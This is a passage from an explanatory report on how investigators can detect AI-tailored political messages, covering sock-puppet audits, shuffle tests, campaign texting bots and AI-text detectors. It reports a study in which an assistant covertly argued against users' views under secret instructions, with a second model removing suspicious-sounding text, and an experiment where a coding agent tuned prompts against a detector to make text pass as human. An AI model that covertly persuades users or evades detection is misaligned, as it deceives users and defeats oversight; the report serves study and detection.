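Recruiting volunteers whom a campaign is likely to target is cheaper than recruiting more volunteers. ADM+S planned to recruit undecided voters for the 2025 election, and the phone study concentrated on key electorates. If all 100 participants had lived in four of Australia's 150 electorates, with about 115,000 voters each, the chance of catching a message sent to 1,000 people within those four would have been about 20%. That is nearly as high as the national chance with the 17,451 German participants. However, the study would have missed messages sent only to other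 electorates, and researchers have to guess beforehand where the campaign will be.

Panels also need rebuilding for each election. The browser stores now list about 10,000 Chrome users and 2,651 Firefox users of Who Targets Me's extension, fewer in total than it had in Germany alone in September 2021.

### Made-up accounts

Researchers who cannot find a volunteer of the right kind can create accounts that are identical except for one trait, such as stated age, make them behave in the same way, and record what each receives. Even identical accounts may receive different adverts by chance, so researchers also need to measure how much those accounts differ. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) describes an early solution by Guha and colleagues, who posed as one profile twice and as a second profile once. The difference between the two identical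 profiles showed how much the adverts normally varied, and only a larger difference counted as a response to the profile.

AdFisher, the tool in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014), automated such experiments on Google's adverts. It set the interests, gender and age range in Google's advertising settings for simulated users, then collected the adverts they saw. It did this mostly on the *Times of India* website, which showed five text adverts per page load.

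Audits with simulated users depend on how realistically those users behave. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) used 25 accounts. In a pilot, accounts passively watched election videos from one side, but this did not make TikTok's recommendations noticeably partisan. A less careful researcher might have concluded that TikTok did not personalise political content at all. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) gave 120 accounts on X a political leaning by choosing whom they followed. To keep the comparison clean, the accounts followed only media and political figures, which few real people do.

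Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, used language models to make the accounts more lifelike. They ran 1,120 on X for 24 days from the 2024 US election. A model read each post and decided, in character, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. There were 14 characters with 80 accounts each. Within a character, some accounts kept the standard profile while others differed only in the age, gender or location that X could see. The quantity of interest is

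Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π],

where Y is some feature of what the account saw, such as the share of right-leaning posts, s₁ and s₀ are two versions of the visible profile, and π is the character, which stays the same. If Δ is not zero, X must be responding to the profile, because the behaviour is the same.

Across all characters together, changing the visible trait made little difference. Within individual characters, there were about twice as many statistically significant effects as expected by chance, some in opposite directions. Roughly half of those effects are therefore probably due to chance, but which ones cannot be identified with confidence from this experiment. An investigator who looked at only one or two profiles could easily mistake chance variation for a real difference or miss a real one.

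A more basic weakness of sock puppets is that a political campaign sending messages to a list will never contact them, because an invented person has no entry in a voter file and no purchase history with a data broker. Sock puppets can show what a platform does with a profile, or what an advertiser does with the platform's own categories, but an investigator needs real recipients to learn how a committee used its own list.

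### A test for tailoring

Once an investigator has messages from people with known traits, they can test whether the messages differ more between groups than within them. Suppose eight volunteers, four nurses and four teachers, each pass on one advert from the same sponsor, and every advert is about either the hospital or schools. Three nurses and one teacher received an advert about the hospital.

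Let the distance between two adverts be 0 if they share a theme and 1 if they do not, and let A be the average distance over all pairs of different people. A suitable measure of tailoring is

D = 2 × A(nurse, teacher) − A(nurse, nurse) − A(teacher, teacher).

Of the 16 nurse–teacher pairs, 10 have different themes, so the average is 0.625. Three of the six pairs of nurses differ, as do three of the six pairs of teachers, so both of those averages are 0.5. Therefore D = 2 × 0.625 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.25.

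To find out whether 0.25 is large, the investigator keeps the adverts where they are and shuffles the job labels. If jobs had nothing to do with the adverts, all 70 ways of assigning four "nurse" labels among eight people would be equally likely.

| Hospital adverts among the four people labelled "nurse" | D | Number of the 70 labellings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 or 1 | 0.25 | 32 |
| 2 | −0.33 | 36 |

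A D of at least 0.25 arises in 34 of the 70 labellings, so the p-value is 49%. The adverts are therefore no evidence of tailoring, although three-quarters of each group fit the pattern. If all four nurses had received the hospital advert and all four teachers the schools advert, the p-value would have been 2/70, or 2.9%. With 20 nurses and 20 teachers, three-quarters of each group fitting the pattern would give a p-value of about 0.4%. The German panel might collect about 15 texts from a large campaign. With seven nurses and seven teachers, at least six in each group would have to fit the pattern for the p-value to fall below 5%.

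Forty people allow about 138 billion labellings, so in practice a computer tries a random selection. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), which applies the method to disputes over whether machine-generated works are distinctive, calculates the p-value as

p = (1 + number of shuffles with D at least as large as the real one) / (number of shuffles + 1).

It measures similarity instead of distance, which reverses the signs but changes nothing else. Tschantz and colleagues recommend shuffling for studies of outside systems because it requires hardly any assumptions about how the system works. A p-value of 0.4% doesn't mean there is a 99.6% chance of tailoring, for the same reasons that apply to AI detectors.

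Texts that a model wrote individually will rarely fall neatly into two themes. Software can instead measure how far apart they are in meaning, using the kind of numerical representation that Brady and Islam used to sort archived adverts. But a model varies its phrasing even when the instructions stay the same, and this random variation can hide a modest difference between groups. Sorting the texts by theme or by position on an issue removes some of this variation. Whoever sorts them should not know the recipients' traits, because they may otherwise take any mention of health as a sign that an advert was written for a nurse.

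The computer must shuffle the labels between people, not between individual adverts. One Australian volunteer donated 25,788 adverts, while most gave no more than 1,000. Shuffling adverts individually would treat that volunteer's adverts as thousands of independent observations, so one person's unusual feed could produce a very small p-value. Trying age, gender, income, party and job in turn until one gives a low p-value can also produce a false alarm. An investigator who tests 20 irrelevant traits at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Investigators should therefore choose the traits before anyone looks at the messages, or use a stricter threshold.

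### Other reasons why messages differ

A low p-value shows that messages and traits are related. It does not show that the sponsor related them.

Campaigns often run A/B tests, sending different variants to random halves of an audience to see which works better. This poses no problem for the shuffle test, because shuffling imitates a random split. A problem arises if the campaign or the platform then sends each group whichever variant it clicked on most, because nurses may end up with the hospital advert without anyone having decided that they should.

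Location more often creates a false appearance of tailoring, since a campaign may send the hospital advert to a whole town in which the nurses happen to live. Shuffling job labels only among people in the same town corrects for this. Suppose each of two towns has two nurses and two teachers, and every nurse received the hospital advert and every teacher the schools one. There are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to shuffle within towns, and two of them give a D as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 5.6%. But if one town has all the nurses and the other all the teachers, shuffling within towns changes nothing, and no calculation can separate job from place. The same problem arises with dates if a campaign changed its theme halfway through and the nurses joined the panel late.

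A platform's delivery algorithm can skew who sees a paid advert in a way that is easily mistaken for targeting. In *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues measured this by spending more than $13,000 on political adverts on Facebook. They ran adverts from Democratic and Republican campaigns with the same targeting, budget and competition. Registered Democrats made up over 65% of the users who saw the Democratic adverts but under 40% of those who saw the Republican ones. They made up 47% of those who saw neutral adverts running at the same time.

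It also cost more to reach users on the opposing political side. Showing conservatives an advert for Bernie Sanders cost $15.39 per thousand impressions, against $10.98 for one for Donald Trump. On the first day, the Sanders advert reached 4,772 conservatives and the Trump advert reached 7,588. The researchers then showed users a neutral advert but made Facebook's system classify it as linking to a candidate's website. Delivery was skewed again. Users' reactions could not explain this, because they all saw the same advert, so Facebook must have been predicting in advance who would find it relevant.

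This would easily produce a false positive in the shuffle test. If 100 volunteers saw the Democratic advert and another 100 saw the Republican one, and 65 of the first group and 40 of the second were Democrats, the p-value would be below 0.1%, even though the advertiser had chosen the same audience for both.

The skew also occurs outside politics and outside the United States. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) found that Facebook delivered job and housing adverts unevenly by gender and race despite neutral targeting, and that both the content and the budget contributed. Bär and colleagues compared the audiences that parties targeted in the 2021 German election with those their adverts reached. Civelli and colleagues summarise the result as systematic discrepancies, with algorithms favouring certain parties and skewing audiences by age and gender. But Ali and colleagues found no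 such skew when they targeted people who had donated to campaigns, so an investigator cannot correct for skew by subtracting a fixed amount.

An investigator could measure the skew for a particular advert by repeating what Ali and colleagues did: buying the same advert again, targeting a broad audience and seeing whom it reached. If Facebook alone produced an audience that was 65% Democratic and the sponsor's original audience was 95% Democratic, the algorithm would probably not explain all of the original skew. The comparison becomes less reliable with time because the platform's system and the political context change.

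### Re-running the sender's system

An investigator who obtains the sender's script can run a much stronger test. In the invented committee's case, the script turned each row of a spreadsheet into a prompt. The investigator could have the model write 50 texts from the row for the 62-year-old retired nurse, change only "nurse" to "teacher", generate 50 more, and compare the two sets with the same shuffle test. Place, date and delivery could not explain a difference, because they would be identical or absent. Morosini and colleagues held an account's behaviour fixed and varied its profile for the same reason.

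The repetition matters because a model usually gives a different answer each time. Two batches from the unchanged row show how much the texts vary when the profile stays the same. The prompt would show that the committee had given the model each person's job, but not whether the model used it. If texts from the changed and unchanged rows are indistinguishable, the committee processed personal data with no visible effect, which could still matter to a data protection authority.

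Re-running the system shows only how it behaves now, and the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model since the election. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses shuffling to test whether two sets of outputs come from the same model, in order to find out which model a company is really serving. An investigator who holds the committee's output file could use this test to compare the old texts with new ones generated from the same prompts. The investigator also needs the file to show that the committee sent the texts to the people in question.

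This kind of test can show whether a chatbot is using a voter's profile or only answering the voter's question. If a nurse asks a party's chatbot about hospitals and a teacher asks about schools, the answers will differ even if the chatbot knows nothing about either of them. The investigator should therefore put an identically worded question under two different profiles. A difference beyond the usual variation shows that the profile affects the answer. Putting different questions under one profile shows how much of the variation comes from the questions. The conversations also need to reveal the same information, because if the nurse mentions her job, the chatbot may use it without having a stored file on her.

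A chatbot can tailor its messages to a stored profile and to the current conversation at once. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it. For some of them, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against their recorded view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The side it took depended on the stored profile and its timing on the conversation, and the two influences would be hard to tell apart in a transcript. While preparing the experiment, the researchers replayed real conversations to see how often the assistant would raise the subject. An investigator could replay each conversation with the recorded view reversed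 to see whether the assistant's argument changes.

### How much tailoring there is to find

The test's success depends on how strongly senders tailor their messages, and persuasion experiments give them little reason to tailor heavily. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages from each participant's personal details. The messages were persuasive, but not detectably more so than messages written without those details. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) attributed more of a chatbot's persuasive power to how developers train and prompt it than to personalisation. The benefit may depend on the issue. Velez and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Tappin and colleagues in which even randomly chosen messages moved opinion on universal basic income,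 but only messages matched to the recipient clearly moved opinion on an immigration policy.

A campaign that took this evidence seriously might tailor lightly, changing a greeting or an example but leaving the argument alone. The differences between groups would then be small, and a panel would need many recipients to detect them. But models can also tailor obviously. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026), an audit of how models write for different ages and genders, includes an energy policy message for women over 65 about "our children and grandchildren" and one for young women that begins "Boost your career". These examples come from the extremes of the collection, so typical messages differ less. Still, sorting messages by theme would catch clichés like these even if no two texts shared a sentence.

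Investigators are unlikely to detect tailoring through its effect on voters. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point of support for a specific policy. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. The persuasive messages argued against the participant's own view or, if the participant was neutral, for a randomly chosen side, so the experiment compared hidden with open persuasion, not tailored with untailored text. A simple survey would need about 13,600 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034, and about 120 in each for an effect of 0.36.

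The hidden messages were also rare. Of the people the assistant was supposed to persuade, 40% never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform to create openings. On average, the subject came up in three conversations per person when the assistant argued for a basic income and in fewer than two when it argued against. The researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week for eight weeks, so the subject came up in about 3% of conversations. An investigator picking transcripts at random would have to read about 100 to have a 95% chance of finding one mention, and a sock puppet that talked only about sport might never prompt any. A second model also checked whether each mention sounded natural. If a mention in the final paragraph of a reply sounded forced, the system deleted that paragraph before the participant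 saw it, which removed some of the passages most likely to make a user suspicious.

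## Campaign texts, calls and chatbots outside the ad archives

Ad archives hold only adverts bought from a platform, so they do not record a campaign's texts, phone calls or conversations with its own chatbot. Yet the best-documented cases of AI writing to individual voters come from these channels. Researchers who studied the AI-generated adverts in Hungary could not show that the wording varied with voters' personal data. But in Wisconsin in April 2026, a political group told reporters that an AI assistant had been answering voters individually.

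### The Wisconsin Supreme Court race

Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate, easily won a ten-year seat on the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Before the election, a group called Defend Our Courts sent texts supporting Taylor to more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). One text invited questions about Taylor's record and added, "I'm a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions any time". The group said over 10,000 people responded. Software from a start-up called Convos handled the conversations.

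About 0.9% of recipients therefore replied. The rest saw only an opening text, which may have been the same for everyone, so the AI-personalised part of the campaign reached about 10,000 people.

Deseret News reports more than 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks. Conversations are a different unit from people who respond. A voter who texts "stop" has responded without having a conversation, and one who asks about Taylor's record on Friday and polling hours on Monday could count as one conversation or two. A sponsor's count and a vendor's count could therefore differ widely without either being false, and reconciling them would require the message log.

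Identifying who ran the campaign was easy because the people involved gave interviews. Joe Bachman, co-founder of Defend Our Courts and managing partner of the consultancy Polaris Strategy Group, explained why he had approached Convos. Taylor's campaign said it could not control what outside groups did.

The evidence that a model wrote the replies is ambiguous. Tom Carroll, the co-founder of Convos, told Wisconsin Public Radio that the software differs from ChatGPT and Gemini, which create new content, because it relies only on data from Defend Our Courts. That description fits a model that composes every sentence from one client's facts, but it fits a system that chooses from answers staff wrote in advance equally well. An investigator could look for the difference by asking the same unusual question several times from a recipient's phone, since a stock answer should come back unchanged.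 This only works while the system is running. Carroll told Deseret News that recipients can text the number with questions for the rest of the campaign, which suggests that it may stop answering afterwards.

Each reply was tailored to one voter's question, which does not require stored data about the voter. The only personal characteristic the group is known to have used is the label "undecided". The label could have come from a survey or from a score in a voter file, and that record would show how the group chose its audience.

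### How a texting agent works

Convos launched in 2025 under the name PubSent. According to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, clients supply candidate biographies, policies and event details, and the company trains an AI agent on them. "Trains" is probably used loosely, because a model that had learned only from this material could not hold a fluent conversation. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* more plausibly describes such agents as large language models that vendors load with campaign-approved material and instruct in how to engage voters.

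In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), Republican strategist Eric Wilson says that a human almost always writes and sends the opening text, and that the AI takes over when the voter answers. According to Campaigns & Elections, however, Convos's agent sends the "starter texts" itself. Convos advises campaigns to keep them short, with an introduction and a question.

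The software has to classify each reply. In Campaigns & Elections' *Political SMS Solved Scale. But Not Replies*, Carroll gives the examples of a voter who wants to find a polling place, one who challenges a policy, and one who wants the texts to stop but doesn't use the standard keyword. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a federal law, requires campaigns to honour that last request. If the voter has asked a question, the model answers it. Carroll told Javaid that this takes less than 30 seconds and works in any language.

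The system then stores what the voter said. A rival product, IONCandidate, answers in the candidate's voice and passes sensitive conversations to a member of staff. The texting company Subtext launched it in June 2026 with the AI firm aKillion. Subtext says the product adds every exchange to that voter's file and uses the exchanges to sort voters into audiences. According to the podcast Tech Talks Daily, Convos also analyses replies to identify each voter's sentiment and alignment.

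Suppose the retired nurse in the invented committee's voter file replies, "Will the hospital stay open?" Anyone who asked the same question might get the same answer, so the answer is weak evidence of tailoring. But her file now records, in her own words and with a date, that she cares about the hospital, which the committee had only guessed before. If next week's text to her opens with the hospital and her neighbour's opens with taxes, the committee has probably used the stored data. An investigator trying to prove tailoring would therefore do better to compare later opening texts with earlier conversations than to study the answers themselves. A vendor's claim that its product can tailor texts this way is not evidence that a particular campaign did it.

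### Phone calls

Campaigns have tried the same idea by telephone. Shamaine Daniels's campaign in Pennsylvania used an AI caller named Ashley. A spokesperson named Joe Bachman, probably the same man mentioned earlier, said that voters' responses were mixed. infonews.ca reports that some people had thorough conversations, while many gave one-word answers as they might to a bank's automated line. When asked about snacks, Ashley said that Cheetos were "known for being both delicious and health-conscious". Mistakes like this can be useful evidence, because no campaign would script that sentence and a caller who says it is almost certainly improvising with a model.

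A 2024 robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice led the Federal Communications Commission to rule that the existing restrictions on artificial voices in calls also cover AI-generated ones, so campaigns can still use AI voices to call people who have consented. In April 2026 a Republican operative told Axios (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*) that AI agents phoning voters to persuade them were still to come. American campaigns seem to be much further along with AI texting than with AI calls.

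Calls also leave less evidence than texts. A text stays on the recipient's phone until they delete it, but a call usually leaves only a number, a time and a duration. The wording survives only if the voter recorded the call or the vendor kept a recording or transcript.

### Who holds the records

| Record | Held by | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of recipients, with scores or labels | Sponsor or consultant | Why the campaign chose each voter | What the model wrote |
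| Conversation logs and tags | Texting vendor | Both sides of every conversation | The model's instructions, unless the vendor kept them |
| Sender registration | The Campaign Registry | Which organisation registered the number | The replies and any use of AI |
| Spending reports | Election authorities | Payments to a vendor | What the vendor did for the money |
| Message thread | Recipient | Both sides of one conversation | Everyone else's conversations |
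| Email archives | Volunteers | Emails sent to the archive's own addresses | Texts, and emails that depend on a real voter's data |

The vendor's logs are by far the richest of these records. They would show each question, answer and time, and perhaps the tags that the system attached to the voter. An investigator might not be able to tell from them why the model gave a particular answer. That would require the instructions and campaign material as they stood at that moment, and both can change during a campaign. In Wisconsin, the material included election details that voters had asked about, according to Deseret News, so Convos may have added some of it after conversations began.

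If the vendor uses a commercial model, the model's provider may also hold the exchange for a short time. The sponsor's AI policy doesn't reliably show which provider that is. For example, Axios reported that the Democratic National Committee bars its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allows Gemini. An outside vendor working for a Democratic group need not follow the committee's rules.

Mobile carriers require sender registration because they want to know who is sending bulk texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers. The Campaign Registry runs the system, known as 10DLC. Carroll writes in Campaigns & Elections that registration exposes a sender's traffic patterns and handling of opt-outs to outside scrutiny. Traffic patterns would be modest evidence of automation. A number that answers 2,000 people in an evening, each within 30 seconds, is probably not run by volunteers, though simple automatic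 replies could be as fast as a chatbot's.

The most useful detail in spending reports is often the payee's name. The Dallas Express' *Chatbots, Deepfakes, And Super PACs* found payments for AI tools in federal and state filings, some of them quite small. A payment to a firm that sells only AI texting is much better evidence that a campaign texted voters with AI than a payment to a general AI company. Convos was formerly called PubSent, so searches should cover both names. If a consultancy hired the vendor, the sponsor's report may name only the consultancy.

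People who receive a campaign text have its wording but often cannot tell who sent it. In October 2024, young voters in Wisconsin received anonymous texts warning them not to vote in a state where they were ineligible. *Voting rights groups request investigation of texts sent to young voters* (Associated Press, 2024) reported that advocates had to ask the state and federal justice departments to investigate. Nothing suggests that AI wrote those texts, but an AI-written text from an unfamiliar number would pose the same problem.

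An investigator should also ask recipients for the whole thread instead of a screenshot. Nathan Rifkin, whose company, Scale to Win, does texting for progressive groups, told Javaid that people can lead chatbots into saying "some pretty horrific things". A screenshot of one offensive reply would not show whether the voter had provoked it.

Volunteers who archive campaign emails sign up to mailing lists and keep whatever arrives. This works well for messages sent to a whole list, but it would not work for a texting agent, because an address or number that never answers receives no individual replies. A volunteer archive of AI conversations would need real voters to donate their threads, and it would have the same problems of panel size and self-selection as archives of donated adverts.

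### Rules that make bots identify themselves

Javaid reported in July 2026 that campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell recipients in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant. New Jersey was then considering requiring campaigns to disclose when they use generative AI to give voters election information. In May, Deseret News found no federal rule on AI disclosure. It counted 29 states that ban political deepfakes or require campaigns to disclose them, but those laws cover images, video and voices, not a chatbot's written answers.

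The phrase "first message" is open to dispute when a person writes the opening text and a model joins in later. The answer would depend on each statute's wording. If the disclosure duty applies to the opening text, every recipient has a copy of the disclosure, but if it applies to the model's first reply, only people who answer will see one. In a campaign like Wisconsin's, that would be about 10,000 people out of 1.1 million.

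Wisconsin is not among the states Javaid names, so the assistant's introduction of itself was probably voluntary. Convos encourages its clients to disclose the AI in the opening text but leaves the choice to them, according to Campaigns & Elections. Andrew Missey, its other co-founder, said some voters seem more willing to reply when they know they are texting with an AI, though he called this evidence anecdotal. Josh Justice, who runs Peerly, a texting company that competes with the AI vendors, told Javaid that campaigns should reveal persuasive bots immediately, and that he did not think it ethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters even with a disclaimer.

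A campaign's disclosure that it is using a bot is strong evidence of automation, because it has little to gain by falsely calling its volunteers a bot. A missing disclosure is only weak evidence that people were answering, since the campaign may have broken the disclosure rule or not been subject to one. To punish a campaign for omitting the disclosure, an authority must first prove by other means that a model was answering, and the proof will usually be in the vendor's logs.

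### The dispute over scale

It is unclear how common such messaging is, and most of the published numbers come from companies with a commercial interest. Carroll told Javaid that Convos worked with 10 political campaigns in 2025, aimed for more than 100 in 2026, and had reached about half of that by July. For comparison, about 470 House and Senate seats were up for election in November, which means more than 900 major-party candidates. Even if all 50 or so of Convos's campaigns had been for Congress, they would have made up only about 5% of those candidates, and the Wisconsin race shows that some were not.

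Vector Political, another vendor, reported 2.5 million texts and between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations in the first half of 2026. That is about one conversation for every 100 texts, close to the Wisconsin rate. Yet the company also says that 5–10% of people respond. Both can be true if the 2.5 million includes several texts to each person and the bot's own replies. With that response rate and number of conversations, the company would have contacted between 200,000 (20,000 ÷ 0.10) and 600,000 people (30,000 ÷ 0.05).

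aKillion's figures need similar care. Subtext describes a campaign of nearly 71,000 texts with a 2% response rate, which makes about 1,400 responses. It adds that nearly 14% of those who "engaged" became donors, giving 115 contributions in all. But 14% of 1,400 would be almost 200 donors, so "engaged" must refer to a smaller group of roughly 800. Someone who adds up vendors' figures without checking such definitions could easily double-count or halve the total.

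Researchers disagree about how to interpret this uncertainty. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay argue that AI-driven microtargeting has had limited use and effect, and that AI's influence on elections has been overestimated. Much of their evidence comes from research into older forms of campaigning, including a 2017 analysis by Kalla and Broockman that combined 40 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on general-election votes. In another experiment, more than 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect.

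Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, who searched for AI in the 2024 American election for CSMaP, think nobody has enough data to draw conclusions about its use. They enlisted the American Association of Political Consultants to collect examples from the people making them, but received very few. Research assistants then searched Meta's and Google's archives by eye for AI labels, which the downloadable data leaves out. Three other teams that tracked AI in elections also found fewer than 100 examples each. A wider search at Purdue University, which included posts by ordinary users, found just under 500 going back to 2017.

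Simon and Altay's evidence makes it unlikely that AI texts are swinging elections, and the Wisconsin figures support the same conclusion. If each of the 10,000 conversations had shifted votes by 21 points, as much as a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, Taylor would have gained about 2,100 votes from 1.1 million people contacted. That assumption is very generous. The real gain was probably much smaller, because opinions on an unfamiliar policy are easier to move than votes, and some of those who replied may have already supported Taylor or only wanted the texts to stop.

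But field experiments on canvassing and adverts cannot show how many campaigns use AI to write to voters. CSMaP's argument on that question is stronger, and the use of private channels supports it further. Its researchers searched public archives and relied on consultants to volunteer examples. A campaign like the one in Wisconsin would not have appeared in the archive search, and would have reached the collection only if somebody had submitted it. Adding a machine-readable AI label to adverts, as CSMaP recommends, would not change this, because text messages never enter ad archives.

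CSMaP suspected that consultants had kept quiet because voters dislike AI. Vendors have since told Javaid that their clients avoid publicity for similar reasons. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political said some candidates want to protect their "secret sauce" and that public opinion of the tool is still unclear.

The cases that have become public also look unrepresentative. Defend Our Courts backs Democratic-aligned judges, and Daniels ran as a Democrat. The third case is Ace Parsi, a Democratic congressional candidate in West Virginia, who told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters. Yet the strategists who spoke to Javaid think Republicans have adopted AI faster. In a March 2026 survey by the consultants' association, which Axios reported, 64% of Republican consultants and 49% of Democratic ones used AI daily. Three cases are too few to prove much,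 and daily use covers many tasks besides texting. But if Republicans use these tools at least as much as Democrats do, some of their campaigns are missing from the public record.

But missing data does not show that hidden use is large. Together, the vendors' figures suggest that dozens of campaigns had AI agents texting voters by mid-2026, and that only a small percentage of those voters had a conversation. The figures exclude campaigns that built their own system from an ordinary texting service and a language model, as the invented committee did, because no vendor would have counted them.

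## Detecting whether AI wrote the text or made the image

A texting vendor's logs would show whether a model wrote a message, but an investigator often has only the message. AI detectors work from the content alone. The best ones now make very few mistakes on long, ordinary prose. Campaign messages are harder to classify because they are often short, may come from a model released weeks earlier, and may imitate a particular candidate.

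### How text detectors work

Most commercial text detectors are classifiers, neural networks trained on labelled examples. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) describes the usual method. Developers collect text written before 2022, when few people used language models, and have a model rewrite each piece without changing its information. The classifier learns to tell the originals from the rewrites. Since both cover the same subjects, it has to rely on wording and style. The developers of Pangram, a widely used commercial detector, also search for human texts that the classifier wrongly flags as AI-written, add them to the training data and retrain it.

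Other detectors use statistical tests. GPTZero, for example, relies partly on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens (words or pieces of words),

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4, and if every token had a probability of 1/50, it would be 50. Models tend to choose probable words, so a low figure suggests that a model wrote the text. But a reminder to vote is predictable whoever writes it.

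According to Fortune (2025), classifiers lose accuracy on text unlike their training data, and statistical tests depend on assumptions about a model's probabilities, which model owners often keep private.

Pangram gives each text a label (AI, mixed or human) and a score from 0 to 1 for the extent of AI assistance, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the campaign used AI. The label depends on a cut-off, and a stricter cut-off produces fewer false alarms but more misses, so researchers often compare detectors at a fixed false-positive rate. At a rate of 1%, a detector would wrongly flag about 300 of 30,000 human-written campaign texts. At 0.004%, the rate Pangram reports for its version 4, it would wrongly flag about one.

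### Long passages and imitated authors

In 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, tested three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, and were all published before 2022. Three leading models wrote two sets of AI passages. For one set, the model received a plain instruction such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". For the other, it read five passages by one of the 99 writers and imitated that writer's style.

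| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) |

Pangram wrongly flagged none of the 495 human-written passages, which is impressive but doesn't establish that its false-positive rate is zero. A detector with a true rate of 0.6% would also make no errors on 495 independent passages about 5% of the time.

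The imitations are the closest match to a campaign that has a model write as the candidate, as the texting product IONCandidate does. Any campaign has five speeches or newsletters to show a model. Pangram missed 25% of the imitated scientific passages but 4% of the imitated blog posts, which are probably closer to campaign prose. Its overall miss rate for imitations was 10%, and would have been 6% if Epoch AI had counted "mixed" verdicts as catches instead of misses.

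Free detectors are much worse. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested four public ones on 3,955 scientific abstracts, each rewritten by 23 language model versions. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best detector caught at most 30.3% of the rewrites from any one version, and less than 10% of those from 18 of the 23. Two of the four detectors were trained on output from GPT-2 and Vicuna, both long out of date. A local election office that relied on a free detector could easily conclude, wrongly, that nobody was using AI.

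### New models and deliberate evasion

When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, Ren and colleagues had it rewrite scientific abstracts and ran the results through the detector Pangram. Pangram labelled only 34% of them as AI-written or AI-assisted, although it detected text from older models almost perfectly. Pangram's developer had reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's output. The researchers could not explain the difference, but suggested that it might come from the length of the texts or from their own prompt and data. A new version of Pangram in May performed much better.

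Detectors again did poorly on new models in the autumn. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested Pangram 4 on mathematical proofs and scientific prose by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and Pangram labelled at most a quarter of the passages as AI or mixed. The paper's own detectors also did worse on these models, but recovered much of the loss after retraining on a small amount of the new models' output. Campaign texts are very different from proofs, so detectors could miss a much smaller share of them.

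Waiting helps an investigator who has saved the messages, because a later version of the detector may catch what the current one misses. But Pangram took about two months to catch up with GPT-5.4, and a model provider's default logs would have expired by then. An investigator should request the logs without waiting for a positive result from a detector.

An operator can also try to evade detection. Ren and colleagues had a coding agent, Claude Code, write an instruction that would make a model's text pass as human. The agent repeatedly revised the instruction after reading Pangram's verdicts on the resulting texts. Pangram's detection rate fell from 96% to 27%, and the rewritten texts generally kept their content. A covert operator might go to this trouble, though a campaign that simply wants cheaper texts has little reason to.

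The researchers propose a remedy that suits bulk messaging. Texts written by the same model with the same instructions resemble one another, so a detector can learn from the whole batch. It compares the batch with texts known to be human and looks for a group that it can separate from them. This caught 93.3% of the adversarial text, compared with 27% for Pangram. An investigator who obtained the invented committee's 50,000 texts would have a large enough batch. However, the method labels whatever differs from the known human texts as AI-written, so it might well flag 50,000 copies of a template that a person wrote. The known human texts would need to include ordinary campaign messages, preferably some from the same sender.

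Human writing also changes over time. When Ren and colleagues trained a small detector on human abstracts from 2010 and AI rewrites of them, it wrongly flagged about 14% of human sentences from 2010 and 27% of those from 2020. Commercial detectors use far more data, so their error rates would probably rise less, but it is becoming harder to find recent text that is certainly human. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 American news articles published on 10 and 11 November 2026, without knowing for certain which were human. It had to use Pangram 4.1's verdicts (188 AI, 812 human) as the standard, so the test measured agreement with Pangram and could not reveal an error that all the detectors shared.

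### Messages too short to test

Pangram requires at least 70 tokens, or roughly 50 English words. The invented committee asked its model for texts of under 50 words, so most would be too short to submit. Even the longer ones would be about a tenth as long as Epoch AI's passages, so Epoch AI's error rates would not apply to them.

Ren and colleagues give a formula for the best result that any detector could achieve:

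balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2.

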